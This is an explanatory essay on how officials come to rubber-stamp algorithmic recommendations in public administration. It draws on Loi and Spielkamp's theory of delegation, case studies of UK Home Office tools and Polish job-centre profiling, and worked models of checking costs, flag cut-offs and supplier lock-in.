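# Induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance in government decisions made with algorithms

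## Delegating a decision to a machine, and how it goes wrong

Public bodies use software to help decide whom to hire, investigate, support, detain or refuse. Much of this software, usually called decision support, gives an official a score, flag, summary or recommendation. The official accepts or rejects it and signs the final decision. Some of these tools are statistical models trained on past cases, and others are short lists of rules that a person could apply by hand.

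Induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance are two ways an official can lose control of an outcome while formally still making the decision. In induced acceptance, she relies on the system because someone else has set its goals or made the alternatives too burdensome. In acceptance through ignorance, she relies on the system but would not if she understood how it works or where it fails. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) introduced both ideas as part of a theory of delegation and used that theory to examine 16 sets of public-sector guidelines.

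Decision support is older than the current interest in AI. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) trace it to operational research, which has applied mathematical methods to production, transport and management since the first half of the twentieth century. They distinguish the decision-maker, who has the power to decide and in theory carries the responsibility, from the analyst, who designs the tool. They also divide a decision into three functions: turning a problem into a question, building a set of workable options, and choosing one. In their example, a transport manager who is dissatisfied with the delivery rounds asks how a driver can serve every client in a day, compares routes and picks one. Software can take over any of these functions, wholly or in part. A manager who picks from routes on a screen still chooses, but an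 analyst may already have decided that routes should be judged by distance and that the driver's lunch stop does not count.

### Ideal delegation

Loi and Spielkamp treat automation as delegation from a human, who can be held accountable for her actions, to a machine, which cannot. She may delegate a cognitive task, such as judging which applicants meet a job's requirements, or an executive one, such as sending rejections. The delegation is ideal if and only if every task she delegates contributes adequately to her goal in the way she intends.

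In that condition the person controls her own actions directly. She controls the machine's actions indirectly, because she sets the overarching goals and has a reasonable guarantee that the machine only carries out her will. She is also fully aware that handing over cognitive tasks affects her own beliefs, and possibly her values. If all of this holds, she keeps full moral and causal responsibility for the machine's actions as well as her own.

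The requirement of self-knowledge is the least familiar part of the account. Bellenguez and colleagues support it by arguing that people who work through a planning tool come to see their problems in the terms its designers fixed. Experienced staff gradually lose the ability to analyse a case in detail, and newcomers never acquire it. The researchers postulate this loss of "ethical skill" from theory and older writing on work, and do not measure it. If they are right, a personnel officer who has spent years reading only the CVs at the top of a ranked list may have taken her idea of a good applicant from the ranking. Her judgement is then a poor check on the tool, since the tool helped to form it.

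Loi and Spielkamp concede that ideal delegation rarely occurs. In the usual case, which they call "imperfect delegation", the machine does not serve the person's goals as she intends, or she does not understand or control it. They illustrate three forms of imperfect delegation with three invented people.

### The personnel officer, the social network user and the dating app user

Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a personnel officer who uses software that scans CVs and rates applicants. She was inadequately trained in the tool's limitations and does not know that she is applying it to cases for which it is unsuited. Management strongly encourages its use as the general rule, and given the company's culture and the time she has, she feels that she has little alternative to relying on it in every case. With different training, incentives and deadlines, she would use it less and spend more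 time evaluating candidates independently. The example illustrates distributed responsibility, in which many people contribute to an outcome, so that it is hard to say who should answer for it. The tool has no "single boss", because managers who never open the software also influence how she uses it.

Their example of induced acceptance comes from outside government. A woman's friends all use the same social network, so she uses it too. The company designed the feed to maximise her screen time, which reduces the time she spends outdoors with those friends, though she would find that more rewarding. She accepts the company's goal only because it comes with a service she has good reason to use and no alternative is as attractive. Her acceptance is induced because the company's goal conflicts with hers and she would lose too much by avoiding the system.

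A consumer app is an awkward model for a public office because the woman on the social network bears most of the harm herself, whereas an official who follows a bad rating passes the harm to an applicant. In their fourth footnote, Loi and Spielkamp say that when an employer mandates the use of a system, the case belongs under both distributed responsibility and induced acceptance. The order from above removes control. Distributed responsibility does not by itself do so, they add, because colleagues can share responsibilities on equal terms and adopt a tool together.

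The footnote does not settle whether an official loses anything when her managers prefer speed to thoroughness, since an employer is entitled to set goals for its staff. The answer has to come from the official's task. Later in the paper, Loi and Spielkamp return to the personnel officer, now a public servant, and describe her goal as ranking candidates fairly and accurately. Deadlines that force her to rank them inaccurately conflict with that public task, whatever she prefers.

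The example of acceptance through ignorance is a man on a dating app whose idea of the ideal partner is so misguided that he is unlikely to succeed. He signs a consent form for a randomised experiment on the matching algorithm without understanding it and lands in the control group, whose members each receive the match the app rates worst. He finds a partner for the first time in his life because the match contradicts everything he had asked for. He had no meaningful control over this result, since he would have turned her down if he had understood how the app selected her. Loi and Spielkamp also include in this category the habits of mind that lead people to use a system when they otherwise would not. One of these is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence.

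All three people are invented, and Loi and Spielkamp give no count when they call these failures "pervasive". But their personnel officer has close counterparts in real agencies. The US Office of Personnel Management sets federal hiring policy. Its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, told agencies in August 2026 that they may be compromising efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI. His memorandum covers tools that screen résumés and that rate, rank or score candidates, and he presents them as a way to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. The office's chief information officer, Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, puts the current average at 87 days. A target like this could put pressure on a personnel officer much as the deadlines do in the example, although neither Kupor nor Starr reports how officers have responded.

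Starr also describes pressure in the opposite direction. An employee who tries out AI risks being accused of misuse, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other parts of the agency, and so "many people freeze". On his account, the memorandum was meant to change that. Institutions determine what employees risk by accepting a recommendation as well as by refusing one, and they can change either risk.

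*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) derives a similar list of problems from principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who hands over a task can keep control of whoever performs it. It names three tensions, which concern whether anyone can understand the decisions (assessability), whether the government can take the task back (dependency) and whether anyone can challenge the result (contestability). Assessability corresponds closely to the dating app user's problem. Dependency adds change over time, which the social network example lacks. As an agency automates, it loses the staff who knew how to do the work by hand and spends money it cannot recover, so returning to manual work becomes more expensive each year, even if nobody intends it. In this paper, the party that delegates is usually a government or the public as a whole. Loi and Spielkamp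 start from the individual at the screen, so their account is the better guide to a single case.

### What accountability requires

Loi and Spielkamp describe accountability as a relation between people that has three elements. Someone must be responsible for an action or choice, which makes praise, blame and legal penalties appropriate. She must be answerable, meaning able and willing to give her reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. She must also be open to sanction, which includes moral blame and loss of customers as well as legal punishment. Loi and Spielkamp note that writers on the subject agree less about this element than about the other two.

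Each failure damages a particular part of the relation. Distributed responsibility makes it hard to find the right person to question or penalise. Induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance damage answerability, as the public-service version of the personnel officer example shows. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the officer for reasons. She replies that she had to rank the candidates and that, given her time and training, the software's rating looked like the fairest and most accurate means available. But the software is neither robust nor accurate for that post, and she does not know why it ranks the candidates as it does. No reasonable person should find her answer satisfactory, even though it is truthful.

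According to Loi and Spielkamp, the official in this example needs to know enough to reason about the tool's purpose (what it is for, and whether that suits this vacancy) or about cause (what would have had to be different for this applicant to rank higher). Nobody expects her to read the source code, but if she can't reason in either of these ways, she can only repeat the score.

Answerability also depends on who is entitled to ask for an explanation. An employee passed over for promotion may have a right to one from the personnel department, but not from the manager who made use of the tool routine or from the company that built it. The public then receives answers from the person who knows least. Loi and Spielkamp draw conclusions from this about blame and democratic self-government.

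### Why opacity and full automation do not mark the boundary

Loi and Spielkamp do not limit their discussion of algorithmic accountability, as many others do, to "black box" models, systems whose workings even their programmers cannot state as rules. They accept that opacity makes acceptance through ignorance more likely. But whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person who receives it, and a scoring rule that its author finds trivial may baffle an untrained caseworker. Managers can also impose deadlines whether or not the model is opaque. The route planner of Bellenguez and colleagues uses classical optimisation, with an objective that anyone can state in a sentence, yet they still find that recommendations encourage people to decide "without mobilising a great deal of questioning".

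Full automation is an equally common boundary, but Loi and Spielkamp reject it for two reasons. First, it is unclear what a fully automated decision would be, since a human always controls the automation and is responsible for it. Second, even a sound definition would be a poor guide to which systems deserve attention. Software that calculates risk scores for a criminal court automates only part of a decision, yet it may deserve more attention than a program that translates foreign company news for a financial newspaper without human help. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also advises employers in *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* that partly automated decisions can carry risks similar to those of solely automated ones, although meaningful human involvement may reduce the risks.

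Loi and Spielkamp replace both boundaries with a stipulated definition, in which "AI" means any delegation of decision-making to a computer system that could open an accountability gap through one of the three failures. The definition is usefully broad because it covers spreadsheet formulas as well as neural networks. It also makes it true by definition that AI can cause accountability gaps, so evidence that a particular system causes one has to come from looking at how people use that system.

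### Two questions that separate the failures

Loi and Spielkamp use examples rather than a formal test to distinguish induced acceptance from acceptance through ignorance. The examples depend on whether the decision-maker would still rely on the tool if the alternatives were no more burdensome for her, and whether she would still rely on it if she understood it.

The woman on the social network stays because she can't reach her friends as easily elsewhere, and she may stay even if she knows exactly how the feed works. Nobody has made it harder for the man on the dating app to look elsewhere, but he accepted the match only because he didn't know where it came from.

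The personnel officer fails on both. Without the deadlines and management's encouragement, she would not use the rating tool all the time, and if she knew its limits, she would not use it for posts it does not suit. Her two problems can also hide each other. If she is trained well but the deadlines remain, she may go on accepting ratings that she now knows to be unreliable. Because her behaviour would look the same, an observer might conclude that understanding made no difference. So one has to ask each question as if the other obstacle were gone. The two obstacles can also share a source. Here, the managers who set her deadlines also decided how much training she received.

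The question about cost needs a limit, because otherwise any use of a labour-saving device would count as induced acceptance. Almost any official would read each application in full if reading took no time, but using a good ranking because reading is slow does not show that anyone has induced her to act against her purposes. Loi and Spielkamp's definition supplies the limit by requiring that another party has imposed goals or requirements that are incompatible with the user's own, or that serve them much less well than an alternative would. The relevant costs are therefore those that other people have attached to the alternatives, such as a quota or a reprimand, when they push the official away from what her task requires.

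Some governments already ask agencies to have the knowledge that the personnel officer lacks. Under the Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026), agencies must train staff before they use such tools, and must understand how a tool that assesses candidates reaches its assessments. The tool must not make the final decision. These duties fall on the agency, as the example suggests they should, because an officer cannot easily discover by herself what nobody has told her to look for. The principles contain much less about time. They suggest that a selection panel review a random sample of applications when AI assists with shortlisting, but they do not set aside hours for this review.

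Accepting a recommendation is not in itself a fault, since ideal delegation consists largely of accepting what the machine returns. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation for 95 of 100 applicants, and an officer accepts all 100 recommendations. She is right 95 times, and a colleague who rejected ten at random would probably do worse. The officer can be criticized for letting five errors through, and perhaps for having no means of noticing them.

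The dating app user is the reverse case, getting a good outcome without control, and the same can happen in an office. Kupor's memorandum requires, among other conditions, that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. An officer who approves a correct ranking without reading it might well meet that condition by luck, but she still could not explain the decision to an applicant who asked. Kupor therefore also requires her to review the documents and justify the decision from them. Where officials merely ratify the output, he treats the tool as a principal basis for the decision, even though a person signed it.

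## How work rules and software make rejection costly

Employers can induce acceptance without forbidding anyone to reject a recommendation. Suppose a caseworker has to complete 30 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 15 minutes for each. She needs ten minutes to check a recommendation against the file and another 15 to explain in writing why she rejects it, but she can accept it with one click. Checking and rejecting a recommendation therefore takes her ten minutes longer than she has for the case. Her manager counts completed cases, so he sees that she is behind but not how many errors she has caught. The easiest way for her to meet the target is to accept the software's recommendations.

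Other rules can also make rejection harder. If a caseworker must use the tool, she cannot set it aside for a type of case in which she has seen it fail. If a supervisor must approve rejections but not acceptances, she has to persuade him and wait for his answer. Fear of blame can also discourage rejection. An official who accepts a bad recommendation can say that she used the tool as her employer told her to, but if she rejects a good one, the file contains her name and her reasons for rejecting it. A cautious official may therefore accept advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

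Most of these rules also have a legitimate purpose. Written reasons for rejection help the people who maintain the tool find its errors, and caseload targets protect applicants from long waits. Such a rule may still lead staff to accept the tool's output uncritically, but its existence does not prove that managers wanted this.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. The fullest official description is in the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The notice settled a dispute over how much the ministry had to disclose about the tool.

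IPIC consists of "business rules" written by Home Office staff. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends the next immigration action for a caseworker to consider. The software applies each rule to the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit operational demands or priorities, and the caseworker receives them in order of priority. She accepts a recommendation if she thinks the action is appropriate and otherwise rejects it. The Home Office says that the tool was not trained on past cases and that it is meant to save staff time searching for the next record to work on.

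The ministry at first refused to release the information that a caseworker receives with each recommendation. In October 2024 it released user guides with parts blacked out, arguing that the full text would help people evade immigration controls. The ICO upheld the redactions. Outsiders therefore know more about how a caseworker accepts or rejects a recommendation than about the information she sees when deciding.

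Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about the tool and described the procedure in *Automating the hostile environment*. Caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group's published accounts do not give the length of either period.

Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* treats the differences in paperwork and time limits as "design nudges" towards acceptance. The argument is stronger for the paperwork, because having to give written reasons clearly makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The effect of the time limits is harder to interpret. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation in haste and notices the mistake later may find that the period for changing it has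 closed. But a longer period for changing a rejection could also make a hesitant caseworker more willing to reject, because she knows that she can reverse it.

The group also points to "punishing targets" and casework backlogs, which would make the extra writing matter more, but it gives no figures for the targets. A newspaper report carried by Magzter, a digital newsstand, said that about 41,000 asylum seekers were subject to removal action and that the number was rising. Estimating how long each caseworker has for a recommendation would also require the number of caseworkers.

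### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office denies that IPIC makes decisions. It told the ICO that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation when the ministry's decision would affect an irregular migrant. It encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate, and it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because a member of staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The ministry also checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year.

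These points answer part of the criticism. The Home Office says it has no quota for acceptances, which would be the most direct kind of pressure, but a caseworker can still feel pressure from a target for completed cases. Entering an accepted action separately in another system makes acceptance take a little more effort and gives staff another chance to notice a mistake, but the colleague who enters it may copy it without asking whether it was right.

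The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation after reading the withheld material in full. It was deciding whether the Home Office could lawfully keep parts of the documents secret, so it did not test how carefully caseworkers review recommendations. Neither the Home Office's reply nor Privacy International's published summaries include a rejection rate. The argument that IPIC induces acceptance therefore depends on the design of the procedure, without evidence of how caseworkers have responded to it.

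The two sides also disagree about what IPIC's recommendations cover. Privacy International reads the training materials as covering deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to European citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, and that its rules play no part in decisions to grant or refuse an application, remove someone or set bail conditions. The ICO agreed with the Home Office on this point.

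If the Home Office is right, a caseworker who accepts a poor recommendation initially focuses on the wrong case, and the decision about the migrant comes later. Each acceptance therefore matters less, but someone whose case moves to the top of the list may still face enforcement action sooner. If a rule wrongly leaves out a case that needs attention, the caseworker has no recommendation to reject.

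### EMRT and the missing options

The Home Office tracks some people on immigration bail by GPS, and officials review each person's tracking every quarter to decide whether it is still appropriate. They use the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) in these reviews. According to Privacy International, the tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag, and recommends whether that person should keep the tag or move to a device that is not fixed to the body. People who carry such a device have to submit biometric information several times a day, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

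Privacy International says that the reviewer can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to continue the ankle tag or to replace it with the other device. This obstacle differs from the written reasons in IPIC. A reviewer who thinks that a person no longer needs any tracking may find that neither option matches her view, even if she has plenty of time and is willing to explain herself.

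The harm score also limits the reviewer, because it determines how long the person stays on each kind of device and so fixes part of the outcome before she considers the recommendation. Privacy International argues that no human is meaningfully involved in producing the score. The group also found signs of an unpublished policy that automatically treats any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. If that is correct, a flat battery or faulty device could count against the wearer, and a reviewer could correct for this only if she knew about the policy.

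Computer Weekly reported Home Office figures showing more than 1,700 reviews with the tool over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. These figures also omit the number of reviewers, so they indicate the scale of use but not the time spent on each review. When the ministry said that a person reviews every recommendation, it was referring to IPIC. It did not address the harm score or the narrow choice in EMRT.

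### Where the complaint stands

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. It argues, among other things, that the human review is inadequate and that the Home Office may be making some decisions by automated means alone, which data protection law restricts. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with the tools, or at least to make the processing comply with the law.

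The ICO has not announced a decision on the complaint, as far as the public record shows. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, recorded no outcome at the end of May 2026. Computer Weekly's headline in August 2025 announced an ICO investigation, but the article described only the filing of the complaint and included no statement from the regulator. IPIC appears to remain in use. In October 2026, UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* relayed a report by the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, that listed IPIC among the ministry's current tools. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions.

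The ICO could realistically issue an order against the ministry. In February 2024, after an earlier complaint from the same group, it found that a pilot scheme for GPS-tagging migrants was unlawful and issued an enforcement notice, according to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*. That ruling concerned the tagging itself, particularly the ministry's failure to assess its effect on privacy.

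### When staff cannot report an error

The ICO has since reprimanded the Home Office over a third system, Helios, whose errors staff had almost no means of correcting. Helios went live on 2 October 2024 and lets border officers search watchlists that other bodies maintain. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected wrong entries in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, Helios users could not amend records themselves and had no dedicated channel for reporting mistakes to the owners of the data. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

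In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported anything because they did not know how. It introduced an online reporting form more than a year later, on 25 October 2025. By March 2026, officers had used the form to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

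Staff sent about nine requests a day when they had no working channel, and between 40 and 50 a day once they had the form. Some of the later reports may have dealt with errors that had accumulated over the year, so the form may not explain all of the increase. Still, the number of records removed is good evidence that the low number of earlier reports did not mean the data were accurate. An agency that treats a low number of objections as proof that a system is reliable could make the same mistake.

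The ICO made no decision about IPIC or EMRT in the reprimand. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* quotes an ICO spokesperson as saying only that the regulator was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's job centres are one example where a figure has been cited for overrides, which are decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. From 2014 to 2019, clerks interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers in a computer, which assigned each person one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could receive. The clerk formally made the final decision and could replace the computer's profile with another.

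Clerks reportedly changed 0.58% of profiles, or roughly one in 170. This figure is of limited use without the period it covers and the total number of profiles, and it leaves out cases where a clerk steered the interview so that the computer produced the profile she wanted. Because it counts changes among all profiles, both correct and incorrect, a rate this low could mean that the computer was nearly always right or that clerks seldom questioned its profiles.

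The usual explanations favour the second reading: clerks lacked time to consider the result, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed that the computer was objective. The first two fit induced acceptance, because the employer makes rejection harder, but more time would not help a clerk who trusts the computer because she thinks it is objective. The Polish figure cannot distinguish these causes, because each would lead clerks to leave the profile unchanged.

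### When checking pays for the official

A simple model shows how these costs combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it describes what checking is worth to the official herself, measured in minutes of her own time. Checking a recommendation pays for her only if

p·d·(b − e) > r

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. Correcting an error is worth b to her, checking the advice takes time r, and justifying a rejection takes time e. She spends r on every check but gains b − e only when the advice is wrong and she notices, which happens in a share p·d of her checks.

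Suppose the tool is wrong in 8% of cases and a check finds half of the errors. The official is willing to spend an hour of her time to correct an error, out of conscience or to avoid a later complaint. The check takes ten minutes, and justifying a rejection in writing takes 15. Her expected gain from checking is 0.08 × 0.5 × (60 − 15), or 1.8 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes the check takes. The table changes one value at a time.

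| Situation | Expected gain (minutes) | Cost of the check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.8 | 10 |
| No written reasons for rejection (e = 0) | 2.4 | 10 |
| Every check finds the error (d = 1) | 3.6 | 10 |
| Tool wrong half as often (p = 0.04) | 0.9 | 10 |

Dropping the written reasons would not be enough, because in most checks she finds nothing to reject and so writes nothing. Even if she also found every error, the gain would be only 4.8 minutes. If she still had to write reasons, the tool would have to be wrong in more than 44% of cases before checking all of them was worth her time. For IPIC, this suggests that the requirement to explain rejections may matter less than the time caseworkers have to read the file, although nobody has published the values needed to test that.

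The written reasons matter more once she has found an error. If e is greater than b, correcting the error leaves her worse off, so she may accept a recommendation that she knows is wrong. Fear of blame can have the same effect without any paperwork, because it makes her less willing to put her name to a rejection.

The model counts harm to the person affected by a decision only to the extent that the official cares about him or has to answer to him. Suppose a wrong decision harms him as much as losing 20 hours would. A check then prevents an average of 48 minutes of harm (0.08 × 0.5 × 1,200) and takes the official little more than ten minutes. The public has good reason to want the check made, even though it is a poor use of time from the official's point of view. An employer could close this gap by counting the time for checks as part of her job instead of leaving her to find it.

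A tool that errs half as often halves an official's expected gain from checking its recommendations, so she has less reason to check, while her managers have more reason to trust the tool. Accuracy is still desirable, because a more accurate tool can leave fewer errors even when nobody checks. If a tool is wrong in eight of 100 recommendations and an official who checks them all catches four of the errors, four remain. A tool that is wrong in two of 100 leaves only two errors without any checking, but the two people affected have lost the chance that an official would notice the mistake.

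The model also treats all recommendations alike, but officials need not. Suppose that ten of the 100 recommendations look odd and that five of those ten are wrong. With p at 0.5, the expected gain from checking an odd one is 11.25 minutes, which is more than the check takes. Only three of the other 90 are wrong, so the expected gain from checking one of them is only 0.75 minutes. An official who follows her own interest would therefore check the odd cases and accept the rest. To do that, she has to know which kinds of case the tool gets wrong and recognise them when they appear.

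## How a supplier's goals enter a public decision

The company that builds a caseworker's software decides what it predicts and how high a risk must be before the screen shows a flag. If those choices suit the company better than the agency, and the agency cannot easily do without the software, the agency accepts them along with the product. The caseworker may then work towards goals that neither she nor her manager chose, even if she has plenty of time for each case and her manager welcomes overrides. This is induced acceptance in its original sense, as in Loi and Spielkamp's social network example, where the conflicting goals come from a designer who does not use the tool. Pressure from the official's own employer can add to induced acceptance but is not necessary for it.

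Loi and Spielkamp write that when the user is a public agency, citizens may have no right to question the designer who chose the goals. The designer need not mean any harm. A company that sells one product to 50 agencies will probably choose settings that most of them can tolerate but that may suit none of them exactly.

### The choice of what to predict

Software often cannot measure what an agency wants to know, so it measures a stand-in. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg call this a proxy. They argue that designers and buyers have reason to pick a cheap or convenient one, because other people bear most of the harm from its errors. They also argue that automation moves discretion from the official to whoever designs or buys the system. When Amazon trained hiring software on its own past hiring, the bias against women in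 those decisions became part of the design.

Employment services may use software to decide who gets a training course. The agency wants to know how much a course would improve each person's chance of finding work, but the software might predict only their chance of finding work within three months. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance without the course and 25% with it, while another would go from 50% to 75%. If the software recommends courses for people with the lowest chances, it will pick the first jobseeker, although the course would improve the second's chance by five times as much. A supplier that has records of who found work, but not of what the courses achieved, can build only a tool that predicts who will find work. The caseworker sees an accurate prediction and has no sign that it doesn't measure how much a course would help.

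### The cut-off for a flag

Even with the right prediction, someone has to decide how much risk justifies a flag. Let p be the chance that a case involves a real problem, c_FN the cost of missing a problem, and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p·c_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP. Flagging is better when the first is larger than the second, which means when

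p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The formula applies when the risk estimates are accurate and correct decisions cause no loss. A supplier who treats a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm will flag every case with a risk above 1/11, or 9.1%. An agency that considers a miss only twice as bad would flag cases with a risk above 1/3, or 33%. The invented caseload below shows what happens to cases between these two thresholds.

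| Estimated risk | Cases | Expected real problems | Supplier's cut-off (9.1%) | Agency's cut-off (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Flag | Flag |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | Flag | No flag |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | No flag | No flag |

The two cut-offs give different results for 300 cases. Flagging these cases finds 60 real problems and causes 240 false alarms. The agency counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as two, so by its values flagging the cases does 240 units of harm and leaving them alone does 120. The supplier counts a miss as ten units, so by its values leaving them alone does 600. Better data would not settle the disagreement, because it comes from how each party weighs a miss and not from an error in arithmetic.

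The caseworker receives 400 flags instead of 100, and a flag looks the same whether the estimated risk is 20% or 50%, so she cannot pick out the 300 cases her agency would have left alone. If the screen showed the estimated risk, she could apply the agency's cut-off herself.

Some products let the customer change the cut-off, but this helps only if somebody at the agency knows the setting exists and what it represents. Keeping the default is also safer for that person. If she raises the cut-off from 9.1% to 33%, she will be held responsible for the 60 problems the tool no longer flags, while few people will notice the 240 false alarms she has prevented.

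Public tasks differ too much for one default to suit them all. Cofone and Strandburg cite the criminal law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. They also argue that refusing food stamps to a family in need almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't need them. In both examples, wrongly deciding against someone is worse than wrongly deciding in their favor, whereas the supplier here assumes the opposite.

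Cofone and Strandburg's example of the opposite tendency is PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen. They cite an analysis in which between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Even at the lower rate, acting on a prediction makes sense only if missing a crime is about 166 times as bad as a false alarm. They attribute this to police departments complaining about missed crimes but not about false alarms, and to the people wrongly flagged having no say. They offer no evidence of how the company responded to complaints. If they are right, the company served its customer's wishes well, and the conflict was between the police and the public.

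### Who configures the system and who uses it

In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish two people who influence the result. A strategic decision-maker, such as a politician or regulator, chooses an algorithm for its expected effect on society, for example on unemployment. A practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker, reviews the algorithm's recommendations and decides individual cases. Tschiatschek and colleagues worry mainly that the caseworker will undermine the strategy, either because she has different values or because nobody has told her what the strategy is.

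Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation based on 506 records of housing in Boston. They trained models to classify homes as expensive or cheap while giving different weights to two fairness goals. A wide range of weights led to decisions that differed in no more than 1% of cases. They conclude that a caseworker who changes only one recommendation in 100 can replace the values of the person who chose the algorithm with other values. But a conflict of values that changes so few decisions may not matter much. No caseworkers took part, and in a related test the model that followed the strategic goals classified only 45% of new cases correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. The simulation shows that a few overrides can shift the outcome, but not how far they do so in a real agency.

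The supplier has no separate place in this scheme. The strategic decision-maker picks the best algorithm from a set, but when an agency buys its software, the companies selling it determine what is in the set. An agency that chooses carefully among three products may find that all three use a cut-off it would not have chosen. A company has then taken over part of the strategic role without any politician deciding that it should.

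### Contracts, updates and the cost of leaving

Many agencies cannot realistically build their own tools. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. The employees said they had little leverage over suppliers and knew much less about the products than the suppliers did. Many of the usual checks apply only above a certain price, so staff can acquire cheap or free tools without those checks. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones may well have even less expertise.

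Even an agency that negotiates a contract may not learn how the product works. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (Hickok, 2022) reports that US federal purchasing rules exclude source code, algorithms and formulas from the information about a product's "form, fit and function" that a supplier provides. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines software that warns colleges about students at risk, argues that technical complexity and restricted access often make a right to audit the product useless in practice. The supplier knows what the software optimises, while the college knows its students and how many of them its advisers can see. In the paper's account, the contract prevents each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions.

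The product can also change after the agency has approved it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) warns that accountability can fail when a supplier changes a system without updating its documentation and tests. In the caseload above, an update that lowered the cut-off from 33% to 9.1% would quadruple the number of flags. Staff would notice that, but they might miss an update that altered the risk estimates and put different people under suspicion without changing the total.

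An agency that dislikes an update can switch suppliers, but switching costs money. Suppose a rival product would be worth £200,000 a year more to the agency, and switching would cost £1 million for moving data, retraining staff and running both systems for a while. If the agency expects to need the software for four more years, it would gain £800,000 and lose £1 million by switching, so it stays. The current product could be worth up to £250,000 a year less than the rival before the agency had a financial reason to leave. This lock-in closely fits induced acceptance, because the agency may know exactly what is wrong with the product and still be right to keep it. Lock-in also tends to worsen as the agency loses the staff who could do the work by hand, which is the dependency that Wuttke and colleagues describe.

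It is unclear how common lock-in is. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, says the UK has more than 1,500 public AI contracts, reportedly worth £3.35 billion. It recommends changing procurement to prevent lock-in, but these figures don't measure how many of the contracting agencies would leave their suppliers if leaving were cheaper.

### A contract in Houston

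The Houston school district in Texas paid for a system that it could neither inspect nor easily correct. It hired SAS, a software company, to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and it used the scores when deciding whether to dismiss teachers. The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court recorded that SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and refused to disclose them to either the district or the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so.

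The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a mistake in one teacher's data without rerunning the analysis for everyone. That would mean paying for the analysis again, and it might change other teachers' scores. The court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they had been denied a fair procedure, and the district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores could not be verified.

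The case is good evidence that secrecy and the price of corrections can deprive an agency of control. It is weaker evidence of a conflict of goals, since nothing in the ruling suggests that SAS wanted the district to dismiss more teachers, and the district chose to use the scores in dismissals.

### Opacity as a principal-agent problem

Cofone and Strandburg offer a general explanation of why suppliers and agencies keep such systems secret. Like Wuttke and colleagues, they draw on principal-agent theory. They treat the public as the principal and both the developers and the users of decision software as its agents, whose work the public cannot fully observe. Tschiatschek and colleagues apply the same theory lower in the chain, treating the caseworker as the agent of whoever chose the algorithm. An agency that buys software is both the public's agent and the supplier's principal, so goals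 can diverge at more than one point.

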